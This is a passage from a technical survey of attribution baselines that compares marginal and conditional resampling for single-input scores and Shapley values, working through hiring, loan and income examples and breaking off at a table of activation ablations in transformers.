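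A neutral reference also does not determine how the replacement in the single-input score should fit with the other inputs. If we copy x from the neutral cases, its score is 7.7, close to the 8 from marginal draws. But about 23 percent of the copied values are negative. These are typically around −2.3 and come from cases where y is about −1.7. Paired with the actual y of 2, they are more than four standard deviations from what the data would predict. Hentschel notes that Shapley values have the same problem, since they combine parts of the explained input with parts of a neutral case, and the result may be neither neutral nor realistic. He treats whether to draw an input independently of the others or given their values as a separate choice from the reference.

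## The case for drawing the input independently of the others

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the right way to resample an input is to draw from its marginal distribution, even though this can produce unrealistic combinations of inputs. In their view, an attribution measures how the model's output responds when someone sets its inputs, and setting one input doesn't change the others. The replacement should therefore be drawn independently of the other inputs, however strongly they are correlated in the data.

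### Setting an input and observing it

The argument relies on the distinction between observing a value and setting it, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. A storm is more likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the chance of a storm. Pearl writes do(X = a) for setting X to a.

To compute the single-input score, we set every input except i to its actual value and let input i vary as it naturally would. If Y is the model's output, its average is then

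E[Y | do(X_-i = x_-i)] = E[f(Z, x_-i)],

where Z comes from the overall distribution of input i. Conditional draws instead give E[Y | X_-i = x_-i], the average output among cases that happen to have these values. In the running example, f(x, y) = x² + xy at (3, 2), the average output is 7 if we set y to 2 and 9 among cases where y happens to be 2. Observing y = 2 tells us that x is probably above its mean, while setting y to 2 tells us nothing about x.

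In the real world, setting one quantity often changes others. A person who earns more may also borrow more. Janzing and colleagues avoid this complication by separating a person's true features from the numbers entered into the model. The two normally agree, but typing a higher income into a loan application changes neither the applicant's income nor any other field. The calculation relies only on the causal fact that the inputs cause the output, so nobody has to know how income and debt affect each other.

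The same separation limits what the score means. A score of +0.2 for income doesn't mean that the prediction would fall by 0.2 if the applicant lost that income, because other fields would change too. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions describe associations and are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which few studies state. Their warning applies to effects in the world. We don't need those assumptions to find an input's effect on a program that we can run with any inputs.

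### A model that hires only men

Merrick and Taly give an example where the choice of draws determines whether an input seems to matter at all. A moving company records whether each applicant is male and whether the applicant is a good lifter. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40 percent are men who don't, and 10 percent are women who don't. There are no women who lift well. The model outputs 1 (hire) for every man and 0 for every woman. For a man who lifts well, the attributions are:

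| Method | Gender | Lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Single-input score, marginal draws | 0.10 | 0 |
| Single-input score, conditional draws | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, marginal draws | 0.10 | 0 |
| Shapley value, conditional draws | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Merrick and Taly object to the last row, which gives half the credit to an input that the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues prove the same point with two binary inputs that always agree and a model that returns the first. As in the decomposition with conditional averages, the unused input gets credit because its value helps predict the input the model uses.

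The single-input score never credits an unused input, whatever Q is, because redrawing that input cannot change the output. But with conditional draws, it can fail to credit an input that the model does use. For example, when the model uses only gender and every good lifter in the data is a man, redrawing a good lifter's gender given lifting always returns "male", so gender scores 0.

Lundberg and Lee based the theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, on conditional averages. Because these averages are hard to compute, the software assumed that inputs were independent and used marginal draws as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think that marginal draws are correct and the theory is wrong, so they consider it misguided to try to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

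They also tested both versions on linear models, including 1,000 models fitted to randomly chosen measurements from smartphone sensors. The marginal version came much closer to the input's weight times its distance from its mean, which they took as the correct attribution. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value equals that product by definition. The test therefore confirms that the software works, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who disputes the definition.

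Marginal draws can also produce odd results, giving different scores to two inputs that the model treats identically. Suppose the model hires only applicants who are both male and good lifters. For a man who lifts well, gender then scores 0.1 and lifting scores 0.5. Merrick and Taly call such differences artifacts of the input distribution. Janzing and colleagues defend them in a similar example, arguing that the value farther from its mean contributes more to the output's departure from the average. By this reasoning, being a good lifter is rarer than being male, so it explains more of why this applicant did better than a typical one.

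Drawing uniformly from all possible values would make the two scores equal, but it can give a lot of weight to unusual values. For example, Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of low income for a well-educated person with no capital gains. More than 90 percent of people in the data also have no capital gains, but a uniform draw is almost never exactly zero. The attribution to capital gains was −0.79 with uniform draws and −0.03 with draws from the data.

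### Quantitative Input Influence

Datta, Sen and Zick had already proposed marginal draws in 2016, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. Their method starts with a quantity of interest, such as the share of women a model would hire, and measures how much it changes when input i is replaced with a value drawn at random from the data, independently of the other inputs. If the quantity is the model's output for one person, the result is exactly A_i with marginal draws.

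They wanted to detect discrimination. A moving company might be able to justify a model that rejects many women because of lifting ability, which the job requires, but not one that rejects them because of gender. Correlations cannot separate these cases. Datta and colleagues trained classifiers with and without gender as an input, on census data about income and on a survey that recorded arrests:

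| Classifier | Correlation of gender with prediction | Average influence of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression, with gender | 0.218 | 0.036 |
| Same, without gender | 0.215 | 0 |
| Arrests, random forest, with gender | 0.262 | 0.109 |
| Same, without gender | 0.259 | 0 |

The average influence here is the probability that a random gender changes the predicted class, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel.

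The zeros follow from the definition, so another of their experiments is more informative. They assigned people to random ZIP codes and made the income classifier reject everyone in a protected group who lived in certain ZIP codes. The influence of gender rose almost linearly with the share of ZIP codes where the classifier did this.

A model can discriminate through a proxy even when sex has no influence on its output. To find proxies, Datta and colleagues measure each input's influence on the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. In the income data, marital status influenced the gap between men and women more than sex did.

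They also found that, for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, redrawing any single input did not change the output. They therefore extended the method to sets of inputs, which they drew jointly, and used Shapley values to combine the results.

### An average of comparisons

Because averaging is linear, we can write the score as

A_i = E_Q[f(x) − f(z, x_-i)].

Each draw gives one comparison between the explained input and a reference, and the score is the average of these comparisons. Merrick and Taly prove the same for Shapley values in what they call the explanation game, where the Shapley value for a baseline distribution is the average of the Shapley values for single references. Conditional Shapley values are an exception because the distribution of references changes with the set of inputs that keep their actual values. The single-input score uses only one such set, so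 even its conditional version is an average of comparisons.

Large effects with opposite signs can cancel in that average, as they did for the hour of the day in the bicycle model. Suppose a similar model predicts 200 rentals at 10 a.m. Changing the hour to 3 a.m. lowers the prediction to 20, and changing it to 5 p.m. raises it to 380. If these two references are equally likely, the comparisons are +180 and −180, and the hour scores 0. The hour would also score 0 in a model that doesn't use it, but there both comparisons would be 0.

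The same thing happened with the income prediction. With references from the data, education's attribution averaged only −0.01. When Merrick and Taly grouped the references by the attributions they produced, education's attribution averaged +0.08 against 28 percent of them, −0.15 against another 10 percent, and −0.47 against 2 percent.

Like Hentschel, they choose the references to suit the question. In one of their examples, a model predicted a 0.28 risk of default for a loan applicant whom the lender would reject. Compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income each had an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants, whose average risk was 0.05, the attributions of these three inputs were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons, 0.10 in the first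 and 0.11 in the second.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, apply the same idea to integrated gradients. They draw a complete reference x′ from the training data and a fraction α between 0 and 1, compute one gradient, and average over many draws:

EG_i = E[(x_i − x′_i) ∂_i f(x′ + α(x − x′))].

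In the running example, this gives x the attribution of 5.5 listed earlier for all the data, compared with a single-input score of 8 for marginal draws. Each draw takes one gradient computation, whereas integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 for each reference. Erion and colleagues needed this speed because they compute attributions during training and penalize the network when, for example, neighboring pixels get very different attributions. One draw per case at each training step was enough because the errors average out over many steps.

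The references are real cases, but like ordinary integrated gradients, the method computes gradients at unrealistic blends, such as one photograph laid over another.

On synthetic data with correlated inputs, expected gradients did better than integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007, calculated as if the benchmarks were 18 independent trials. But the benchmarks are variations on a few tests that use the same data, and most of the differences are only a few percent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

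In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) try to make averaging over baselines faster by drawing them only from the line between one fixed baseline and the input. The average then becomes a single weighted integral, which takes no longer to compute than ordinary integrated gradients. They also report one third of the variance of ordinary integrated gradients when gradients are noisy. However, for a linear model the weights also halve the attribution, so the noise is slightly larger relative to the attribution than with the ordinary method. Path sampling also brings back the fixed baseline, which expected gradients was meant to avoid.

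### Combinations that training never constrained

The main objection to marginal draws is that the model has to make predictions for impossible cases. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Redrawing pregnancy independently tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women, and nothing in training determines what it should predict for pregnant men.

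If x and y are always equal in the training data, the functions x, y and x + 100(x − y)² make identical predictions on every training case. But resampling x from a marginal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 gives it scores of 1, 0 and −199, respectively, at x = y = 1. The network's architecture and training procedure, not the data, determine which of these functions it learns.

Hooker and Mentch tested this on simulated data with ten inputs, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. They measured importance with the permutation test. With independent inputs, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked the inputs correctly. When they gave the first two inputs a correlation parameter of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked these two above three other inputs with the same weight, and often above one whose weight was 20 percent larger.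 Linear regression still ranked the inputs correctly.

In a simpler simulation, only the first of two correlated inputs affected the outcome. A forest trained on 200 cases learned this where it had data. Outside that region, its predictions also depended on the second input, because each tree predicted the average outcome of nearby training cases.

These results also apply to the single-input score because it uses the same replacements. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a perfect predictor with squared loss, permutation importance equals the average of [f(x) − f(z, x_-i)]², so it averages the squares of the differences that A_i averages. The paper extends the objection to SHAP, which relies on similar combinations.

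In the running example, about 18 percent of marginal draws for x are more than three conditional standard deviations from the mean of x given y = 2, compared with only 0.3 percent of conditional draws. If a network learned the function well but its predictions for those 18 percent were 20 too high, the score would fall from 8 to about 4.4, and the error would barely show up in a test on ordinary data.

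Hooker and Mentch compare the forest's importance scores with the function that generated the data, but the position of Janzing and colleagues suggests that an attribution should explain the forest itself. If the forest responds to the second input in some region, a score that includes this response describes the forest correctly. Such behavior can matter in practice, because models sometimes receive unusual inputs. Janzing and colleagues mention image classifiers that fail after tiny adversarial changes as a reason to want attributions.

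This is a good reply if we want to know whether a model can respond to an input at all. It is less convincing for explaining an ordinary prediction, because the score may then depend mostly on behavior that never occurs in normal use.

### Models built to exploit the gap

Someone who knows an auditor will use marginal draws can exploit this. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built models that follow one rule for realistic inputs and another for unrealistic ones, so the explanation mostly reflects the second rule.

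The moving company could do the same. Suppose its model hires every man and any woman who lifts well. No such woman has applied, so on the actual applicants this model makes the same decisions as the one that hires only men. But for the man who lifts well, gender now scores 0 instead of 0.1, because redrawing his gender produces a woman whom the model would hire. For a woman who doesn't lift well, lifting now scores −0.5 instead of 0, so her rejection seems to be partly about lifting. Her gender still scores −0.9, because redrawing it produces men who don't lift well, and many real applicants fit that description. The disguise works only when the replacement creates a combination that no real applicant has.

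These scores are arguably correct, since a woman who lifted well would get the job. But the company may have added the rule because it knew that no such woman would apply, so an auditor should also check the model's decisions on real applicants. In this case, that check would show that the model rejected every woman.

*RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps marginal draws but excludes those outside a region that resembles the data. A separate classifier determines which combinations belong to the region, so the scores depend on how good it is. In the running example, excluding draws more than three conditional standard deviations away lowers the score only from 8 to 7.9, because the excluded outputs happen to have nearly the same average as the rest. But for the man who lifts well, the restriction excludes every woman, so gender scores 0 even under the openly discriminatory model.

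### Choosing the background sample

In practice, replacement values come from a finite set of rows called the background sample. Advice on its size varies. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of unwanted signal in a Hubble telescope camera, used 250 random observations and cites guidance in SHAP's documentation that 100 to 1,000 is generally adequate. Merrick and Taly note that SHAP's general-purpose implementation gives a warning above 100. In the running example, increasing the sample from 100 rows to 1,000 reduces the standard error from about 1 to 0.3. No fixed number suits every model, because the number of rows needed depends on how much the resampled outputs vary.

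A common way to save computation is to replace the data with a few cluster centers, weighted by the size of each cluster. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that this changes the quantity being estimated. A random sample approximates the scores for the full data, and so does a sample chosen by kernel thinning, which selects a small set of representative rows. Cluster centers define a different baseline because they leave out the variation within each cluster.

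We can work out the size of this effect for the running example. The table clusters the marginal distribution of x as accurately as possible and compares the result with random rows:

| Number of points | Score with cluster centers | Standard error with random rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 3.5 |

The correct score is 8, so using eight cluster centers gives an error of only 0.1, while eight random rows would typically give a much larger error. Clustering is therefore the better choice for a single input, despite its bias. The bias could be much larger with many inputs, because a few clusters cannot capture the variation in all of them.

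With tree models, using every background row avoids the choice. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) presents an algorithm that, for each leaf, groups the background rows by which tests they pass on the path to that leaf. Rows with the same pattern have the same effect at that leaf, so the algorithm only has to count them. After the counting is done, the time to explain a case doesn't grow with the number of background rows.

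Other work selects rows that resemble the explained case. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) uses weighted cosine similarity to find a background for each anomaly. This makes unrealistic combinations of inputs less likely, but it changes what the score measures. If similar rows in the running example had x values with a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5, the score would be 3.25 instead of 8. If the similarity measure includes input i, Q also depends on x_i, which is undesirable in a baseline.

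Whoever chooses the rows can also bias the result on purpose, which Laberge and colleagues have studied for SHAP. For the model that hires only men, any man's gender score equals the share of women in the background. A company that supplied a background with 2 percent women instead of 10 percent would reduce the score from 0.10 to 0.02. An auditor could detect this by comparing the share of women in the background with the share in the full data. With marginal draws, the single-input score depends only on the distribution of input i, so the auditor need check only that distribution. Shapley values depend on how the inputs vary together, which is harder to verify.

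A less obvious method is to draw many random samples and keep the most convenient one. In the running example, someone who drew 1,000 samples of 100 rows each would typically find one that gives x a score of about 4.5 instead of 8, and every row in it would be genuine. Auditors can prevent this by drawing the sample themselves, or by using all the rows if the model is fast enough.

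## The case for drawing the input given the others

Drawing an input from its marginal distribution began as a shortcut. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko defined the output without input i as an average over the values that input could take given all the others. The conditional distribution was too hard to model, so they assumed that the inputs were independent, which let them use the marginal distribution instead. Zintgraf and colleagues call this a very crude approximation for images, where a pixel usually resembles its neighbors, and they returned to the original conditional formula.

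The main argument for conditional draws is that they test the model only on the kind of cases it learned from. If X is a random case and we redraw X_i from its distribution given X_-i, the new case has the same distribution as X. With marginal draws, this is true only if input i is independent of the others. Marginal draws splice two cases together. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) describe the results as garbage in, garbage out.

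The conditional score, f(x) − E[f(X) | X_-i = x_-i], measures how far learning input i moves the best guess of the model's output. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of disease from several fields, including a blood test. Before the test result arrives, the best guess is the model's average output given the other fields. Once the result is known, the model outputs f(x), and the score is the difference between that output and the earlier guess.

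If f equals the true probability of the disease, the conditional average is the true probability given everything except the test. Frye and colleagues prove this for any set of missing inputs. They also tested the result on survey data about drug use by training 1,024 random forests, one for each subset of ten yes-or-no inputs, and measuring how much accuracy each input added. These measurements agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single forest trained on all ten inputs. For a good model, conditional draws can therefore be used instead of retraining without an input.

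### Estimating the conditional distribution

Zintgraf and colleagues resample a 10-by-10-pixel patch given the 96 pixels around it in a 14-by-14 patch. On photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone, the conditional scores were more concentrated around the object, while the marginal scores highlighted pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbors. Zintgraf and colleagues judged this by eye, and a more concentrated map is not necessarily more accurate.

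Language models make conditional draws much easier for text. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) hide one word of a sentence and use BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, to estimate the probability of each word in its vocabulary at that position. They run the classifier with each candidate and average the outputs, weighted by these probabilities.

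One of their examples is the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, so the comma seems to matter. Replacing it with "not" lowers it to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so this replacement lowers the average by about 0.001.

BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a probability below 0.00001 and rescale the rest. The skipped words could have a combined probability as high as about 0.3, but only if almost every word were just below the threshold.

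They compared their method with padding on movie reviews:

| Test | Padding | BERT draws |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability as top-ranked words are replaced (lower is better) | 0.528 | 0.497 |
| Share of positive words among the ten highest scores (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Average score of neutral words (closer to zero is better) | 0.175 | 0.053 |

The first test favors the method because BERT also supplies the replacement words used in the test. The other two are more independent because they rely on human labels of individual words. But a method with smaller scores overall would also do well on the third test, so the second is probably the best evidence.

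For tabular data, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proposes four estimators. The first assumes that the inputs are jointly normal. The second, a Gaussian copula, converts each input to a normal scale, samples on that scale and converts back, so it assumes normality only for the dependence between inputs. The third, called empirical, takes replacement values from training cases that resemble the case being explained and gives closer cases more weight. The fourth uses the empirical method when it conditions on at most three inputs and one of the first two methods otherwise.

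They tested these on a tree-based model with ten skewed, heavy-tailed inputs. The average error in the Shapley values was 1.18 with marginal draws, 0.53 with the copula, 0.38 with the normal distribution, 0.31 with the empirical method and 0.20 with the best combination. Aas and colleagues define the correct answer as the conditional Shapley value, so the test compares how closely the methods estimate that value without establishing that it is the right one to estimate.

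Frye and colleagues offer two methods for larger problems. One trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each case into a few numbers and reconstructs the case from them. A second encoder learns to find suitable numbers from only some of the inputs, and the decoder fills in the rest. The other method trains a network to predict f(x) directly from the inputs that remain, so it needs no draws.

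### Detecting outliers

One of their experiments has a correct answer that doesn't depend on how attribution is defined. They simulated data with 20 inputs. In 99 percent of cases, all 20 inputs are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1 percent, the first five inputs are noisy readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with 100 percent accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the first five inputs.

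Marginal Shapley values failed to do this for about a quarter of outliers when the noise was very low, and for about two thirds when its standard deviation was 0.15. Conditional Shapley values failed far less often. Splicing caused the errors by combining readings of 0 with readings of 1, which produced new outliers.

This is strong evidence for conditional Shapley values, but it does not apply to the single-input score. Suppose we redraw the first input of an outlier given the other 19. Inputs 2 to 5 disagree with the remaining 15, so the case is clearly an outlier, and the first input must disagree too. The draw therefore returns almost the same value, and the score is close to zero. The same is true of each of the 20 inputs, so conditional resampling does not explain why the case is an outlier. The Shapley values succeed because they also use the model's output when most of the inputs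 are unknown. For the single-input score, marginal draws should work better here, since about half of them make the first input agree with the majority.

### Inputs that the model ignores

The single-input score never gives credit to an input the model doesn't use, so critics' objection that conditional methods do this does not apply to it. If f does not depend on x_i, then f(z, x_-i) = f(x) for every z, so A_i = 0 for any Q, including a badly estimated one.

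Conditional Shapley values do not have this guarantee, as we saw with the model that hires only men. Suppose we keep the data of the running example but use a model that returns x and ignores y. With neither input known, the expected output is 1, the mean of X. Learning first that y = 2 raises the expected output to 2, because y helps predict x. If we already know that x = 3, learning y leaves it at 3. The Shapley value of y is therefore (1 + 0)/2 = ½, and that of x is (2 + 1)/2 = 1½. The single-input score of y is 0, because it uses only the change from learning y when x is already known.

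*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect on a health survey of 25,535 people. Its linear model predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When the researchers added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit although it was not an input to the model, and the other inputs received less.

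Both groups consider this useful for finding hidden discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income and then adjusted it to respond as little as possible to sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 percent of people. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero when averaged over the dataset, but the conditional values were similar for both networks. The single-input score cannot reveal a proxy for sex with any baseline, because changing the recorded sex hardly changes the adjusted network's output. However, conditional Shapley values do not show whether a model uses sex itself or only inputs related to it.

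### Inputs that are copies of each other

Conditional resampling has the opposite problem of giving no credit to an input that the model relies on, as with gender in the hiring model. Suppose a form records the same income twice, as x₁ and x₂, and the model returns x₁. Drawing x₁ given x₂ always produces the original value, so the output doesn't change and x₁ gets no credit.

With conditional draws, x₂ determines x₁, so every draw has z = x₁ and the score is

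A_1 = x₁ − x₁ = 0.

x₂ also scores 0, because the model ignores it. With marginal draws, the average of z is μ, so x₁ scores x₁ − μ and x₂ scores 0. For conditional Shapley values, the expected output is μ when we know neither input and x₁ when we know either or both. In each ordering of the inputs, the first receives x₁ − μ and the second receives 0. Each input comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets (x₁ − μ)/2.

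For inputs that are similar without being exact copies, the score shrinks gradually. Chen and colleagues use the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), where all inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and only x₂ and x₃ are correlated. With jointly normal inputs, we can calculate the scores exactly:

| Correlation | Conditional scores of x₂, x₃ | Conditional Shapley values of x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
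| 0 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5 | 2.25, 2.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.2, 0.3 | 2.45, 2.55 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

The marginal scores are 2 and 3 in every row. At a correlation of 0.9, x₂ and x₃ together raise the output by 5, but their conditional scores sum to 0.5.

Frye and colleagues consider it an advantage that conditional methods give the same explanation for any two models that agree on the data. When x and y are always equal in the data, the functions x, y and x + 100(x − y)² have very different marginal scores, but all three give both inputs a conditional score of 0. Conditional scores are therefore unaffected by a model's strange behavior on impossible cases. But scores of 0 for both inputs are not a useful explanation when the output is far from average.

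The remedy is to redraw similar inputs together, given everything outside the group. In the example with two copies, redrawing both gives the group a score of x₁ − μ. Aas and colleagues suggest something similar for Shapley values. They grouped the 28 inputs of a mortgage model into 12 clusters by correlation and added up the Shapley values within each cluster. Adding doesn't work for the single-input score, because each copy scores zero on its own and the sum is therefore zero.

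### When the conditional model is wrong

A common error in estimating the conditional distribution is to condition too loosely. In the empirical method, a bandwidth determines how quickly a training case loses weight as its other inputs move away from those of the explained case. A narrow bandwidth uses few cases, so the estimate is noisy. A wide one includes cases that are not very similar, and in the limit it gives marginal draws. For the running example, with distance measured in standard deviations of y, the average results are:

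| Bandwidth | Score of x | Share of the data effectively used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.03 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 6.56 | 53% |
| 1 | 7.25 | 82% |
| Unlimited | 8 | 100% |

The correct conditional score is 6. A user who chooses a bandwidth of 1 gets a score between the conditional and marginal scores. This score is correct for neither question.

With more inputs, there may be no good bandwidth. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the case being explained is average in all of them. With three inputs, about 112 of 2,000 training cases will be within half a standard deviation of it in every input, but with nine inputs the expected number is 0.35. Correlated inputs leave somewhat more. Aas and colleagues found that the empirical method worked very well when it conditioned on few inputs and did worse than the normal methods when it conditioned on more. The single-input score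 always conditions on all the inputs but one, which is hardest for this estimator.

Assuming a normal distribution avoids this difficulty but can give the wrong shape. Suppose that, given the other inputs, x is either −1 or 1 with equal probability. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance often produces values near 0, which never occur in the data. If the network returns the absolute value of x, the correct score at x = 1 is 0, but the network's output averages 0.80 over the normal draws, which gives a score of 0.20. A poor conditional model can therefore produce the unrealistic inputs that conditional draws were meant to avoid.

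The drug survey shows how large such errors can be. Its ten yes-or-no inputs allowed Frye and colleagues to compute the conditional averages directly from the data and compare their estimators with this optimum:

| Method | Mean squared error | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 0.0634 | 0.0198 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0536 | 0.0100 |
| Direct prediction | 0.0441 | 0.0005 |
| Computed from the data | 0.0436 | 0 |

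Even the optimum has some error, because the remaining inputs do not fully determine the output. The excess over this minimum is the average squared error of the estimated conditional averages. Its square root, in units of probability, is about 0.14 for marginal draws, 0.10 for the autoencoder and 0.02 for direct prediction. The autoencoder therefore removed only about half of the squared error that comes from ignoring dependence between inputs.

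Direct prediction loses the guarantee for unused inputs, even though it looks clearly better. When we draw a replacement for an input, the other inputs keep their values, so replacing an unused input doesn't change the output. With direct prediction, we subtract a separate model's estimate from the actual output, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose f returns y² and ignores x, and we fit a straight line to predict the output from y in the running data. At y = 2 the line predicts 6, while the actual output is 4, so the unused x gets a score of −2. A more flexible model would reduce this error but rarely remove it completely.

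### Recent comparisons of estimators

*shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values in R and Python, divides the methods into the same two groups. Some draw samples from an estimated distribution, and the others use regression to predict the model's output from a subset of its inputs. In earlier comparisons, fitting a separate regression for each subset was usually the most accurate regression method, but training a neural network for every subset took too long.

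Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training by using TabPFN, a network trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets that can make predictions for a new table without retraining. They simulated eight jointly normal inputs and explained a model with curved effects and interactions. Methods that assume a normal distribution were the most accurate, as expected, but they became notably worse when the data came from a different distribution. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, and it did better than the autoencoder and the other flexible sampling methods when neighboring inputs had a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9. They report that across all their tests, including those on five real datasets, TabPFN was usually the best method and otherwise only slightly worse than the best.

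*Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (Aanes, 2025) reduces the computation for a linear regression model from hours to minutes or seconds by fitting the regressions for all subsets jointly, which in one case meant more than two million regressions. The single-input score needs only one regression for each input, which predicts the output from all the others. Two million subsets correspond to 21 inputs, so 21 regressions would be enough. The amount of computation that conditional Shapley values require is therefore not a good reason to avoid conditional single-input scores.

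Measuring the uncertainty of the estimates is harder. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that nearly all work on the conditional version gives estimates without confidence intervals. It develops these intervals for importance over a whole dataset. For a single case, a simple check is to compute the score with two very different estimators, such as normal draws and a flexible regression. If the results differ a lot, the score depends heavily on the choice of estimator.

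More realistic replacements may not help the people who read the explanations, either. In an audit, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that conditional Shapley values made human analysts significantly more confident but no more accurate.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional draws are right in general. They call marginal Shapley values "true to the model" because these credit only the inputs that the model uses, and conditional ones "true to the data" because these spread credit among inputs that carry the same information. They illustrate each with an experiment.

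The first experiment used a bank's model for predicting whether applicants will fail to repay a loan. Each applicant's inputs were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten of them were set to their means in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. But the model was a logistic regression, whose log-odds are linear in the inputs. Setting an input to its mean therefore changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value, so no other ranking could have lowered the predicted risk faster. The experiment shows what marginal values measure, but it isn't independent evidence for them.

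In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues wanted to find the genes that influence how patients respond to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one input from a correlated group and leave out the rest. They found more of the 40 genes with conditional Shapley values than with marginal ones, because the conditional values also gave credit to genes that the lasso had left out.

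Switching to an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated inputs, also let marginal Shapley values find a similar number of genes. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to choose a suitable model than to use a more complicated attribution method.

The distinction fits the single-input score less well. A gene that the lasso ignores scores 0 with any baseline, so conditional draws cannot recover it. A gene that the lasso uses scores lower under conditional draws when correlated genes can predict it, even if the model depends on it heavily. The conditional score measures what an input adds to the others, which is useful for deciding whether a costly blood test was worth doing. Marginal draws are better for finding out which inputs a model depends on.

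### Changing the inputs instead of the draws

We can also keep replacements realistic by describing each case with a different set of quantities. If these are independent, marginal and conditional draws are identical, and we can change one quantity at a time without creating an impossible case. Chen and colleagues consider this a promising way to resolve the dispute. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) applies a similar idea to radar images. Its method trains one network to generate an image from a short list of numbers and another to recover the list from an image. It then varies the numbers, so every altered image is one that the generator can produce.

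The attributions then apply to the new quantities, not the pixels, and there is more than one way to choose these quantities. In the running example, we can write x = y + e, where e is independent of y and has mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 3 and y = 2, e is 1. Redrawing e gives a score of 6, which is the conditional score of x. Redrawing y while holding e at 1 also changes x, and gives a score of 3.

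But we could equally well start from x and write y = ¼ + ¾x + e′, where e′ is independent of x. Redrawing x, which now also moves y, gives a score of 6.5. Redrawing e′ gives −1.5, the conditional score of y. So the score attributed to y is 3 in the first description and −1.5 in the second, although both use independent quantities and only realistic cases. If we know that y influences x in the real world, the first description is the natural one. Without such knowledge, we cannot tell from the data which to use.

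## Baselines for activations inside a network

Every baseline so far has replaced an input to the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside a network, apply the same idea to values that the network computes from its inputs. They mostly study transformers, the networks used for language models. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and stores a list of numbers for each one. Attention heads copy information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks transform each token's list separately. The output of a head, a block or a single neuron is called its activation.

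We can treat a component as an input by cutting the network just after it. The rest of the network is then a function f of the component's activation x_i and its other inputs x_-i, which include the prompt and the activations that the component cannot affect. The score is still f(x) − E_Q[f(z, x_-i)], but z is now a replacement activation, usually a vector. The output f is often a logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one.

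Components after the replaced activation respond to the new value, so if a later head compensates for the loss, the score includes that compensation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a narrower intervention that replaces the activation on a single edge, so that only one later component receives the new value and the others still receive the original.

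The dispute over marginal and conditional draws is also different inside a network. Li and Janson point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a neuron's value typically follows almost exactly from the values of the other neurons in its layer. Nearly any replacement is therefore off-distribution. Conditional draws would avoid this, but they would return almost the original value, as they do for an input that is a copy of another, so every neuron would score close to zero.

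### Five replacements

Researchers mainly use these replacements:

| Ablation | Replacement for the activation | Type of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Fixed value |
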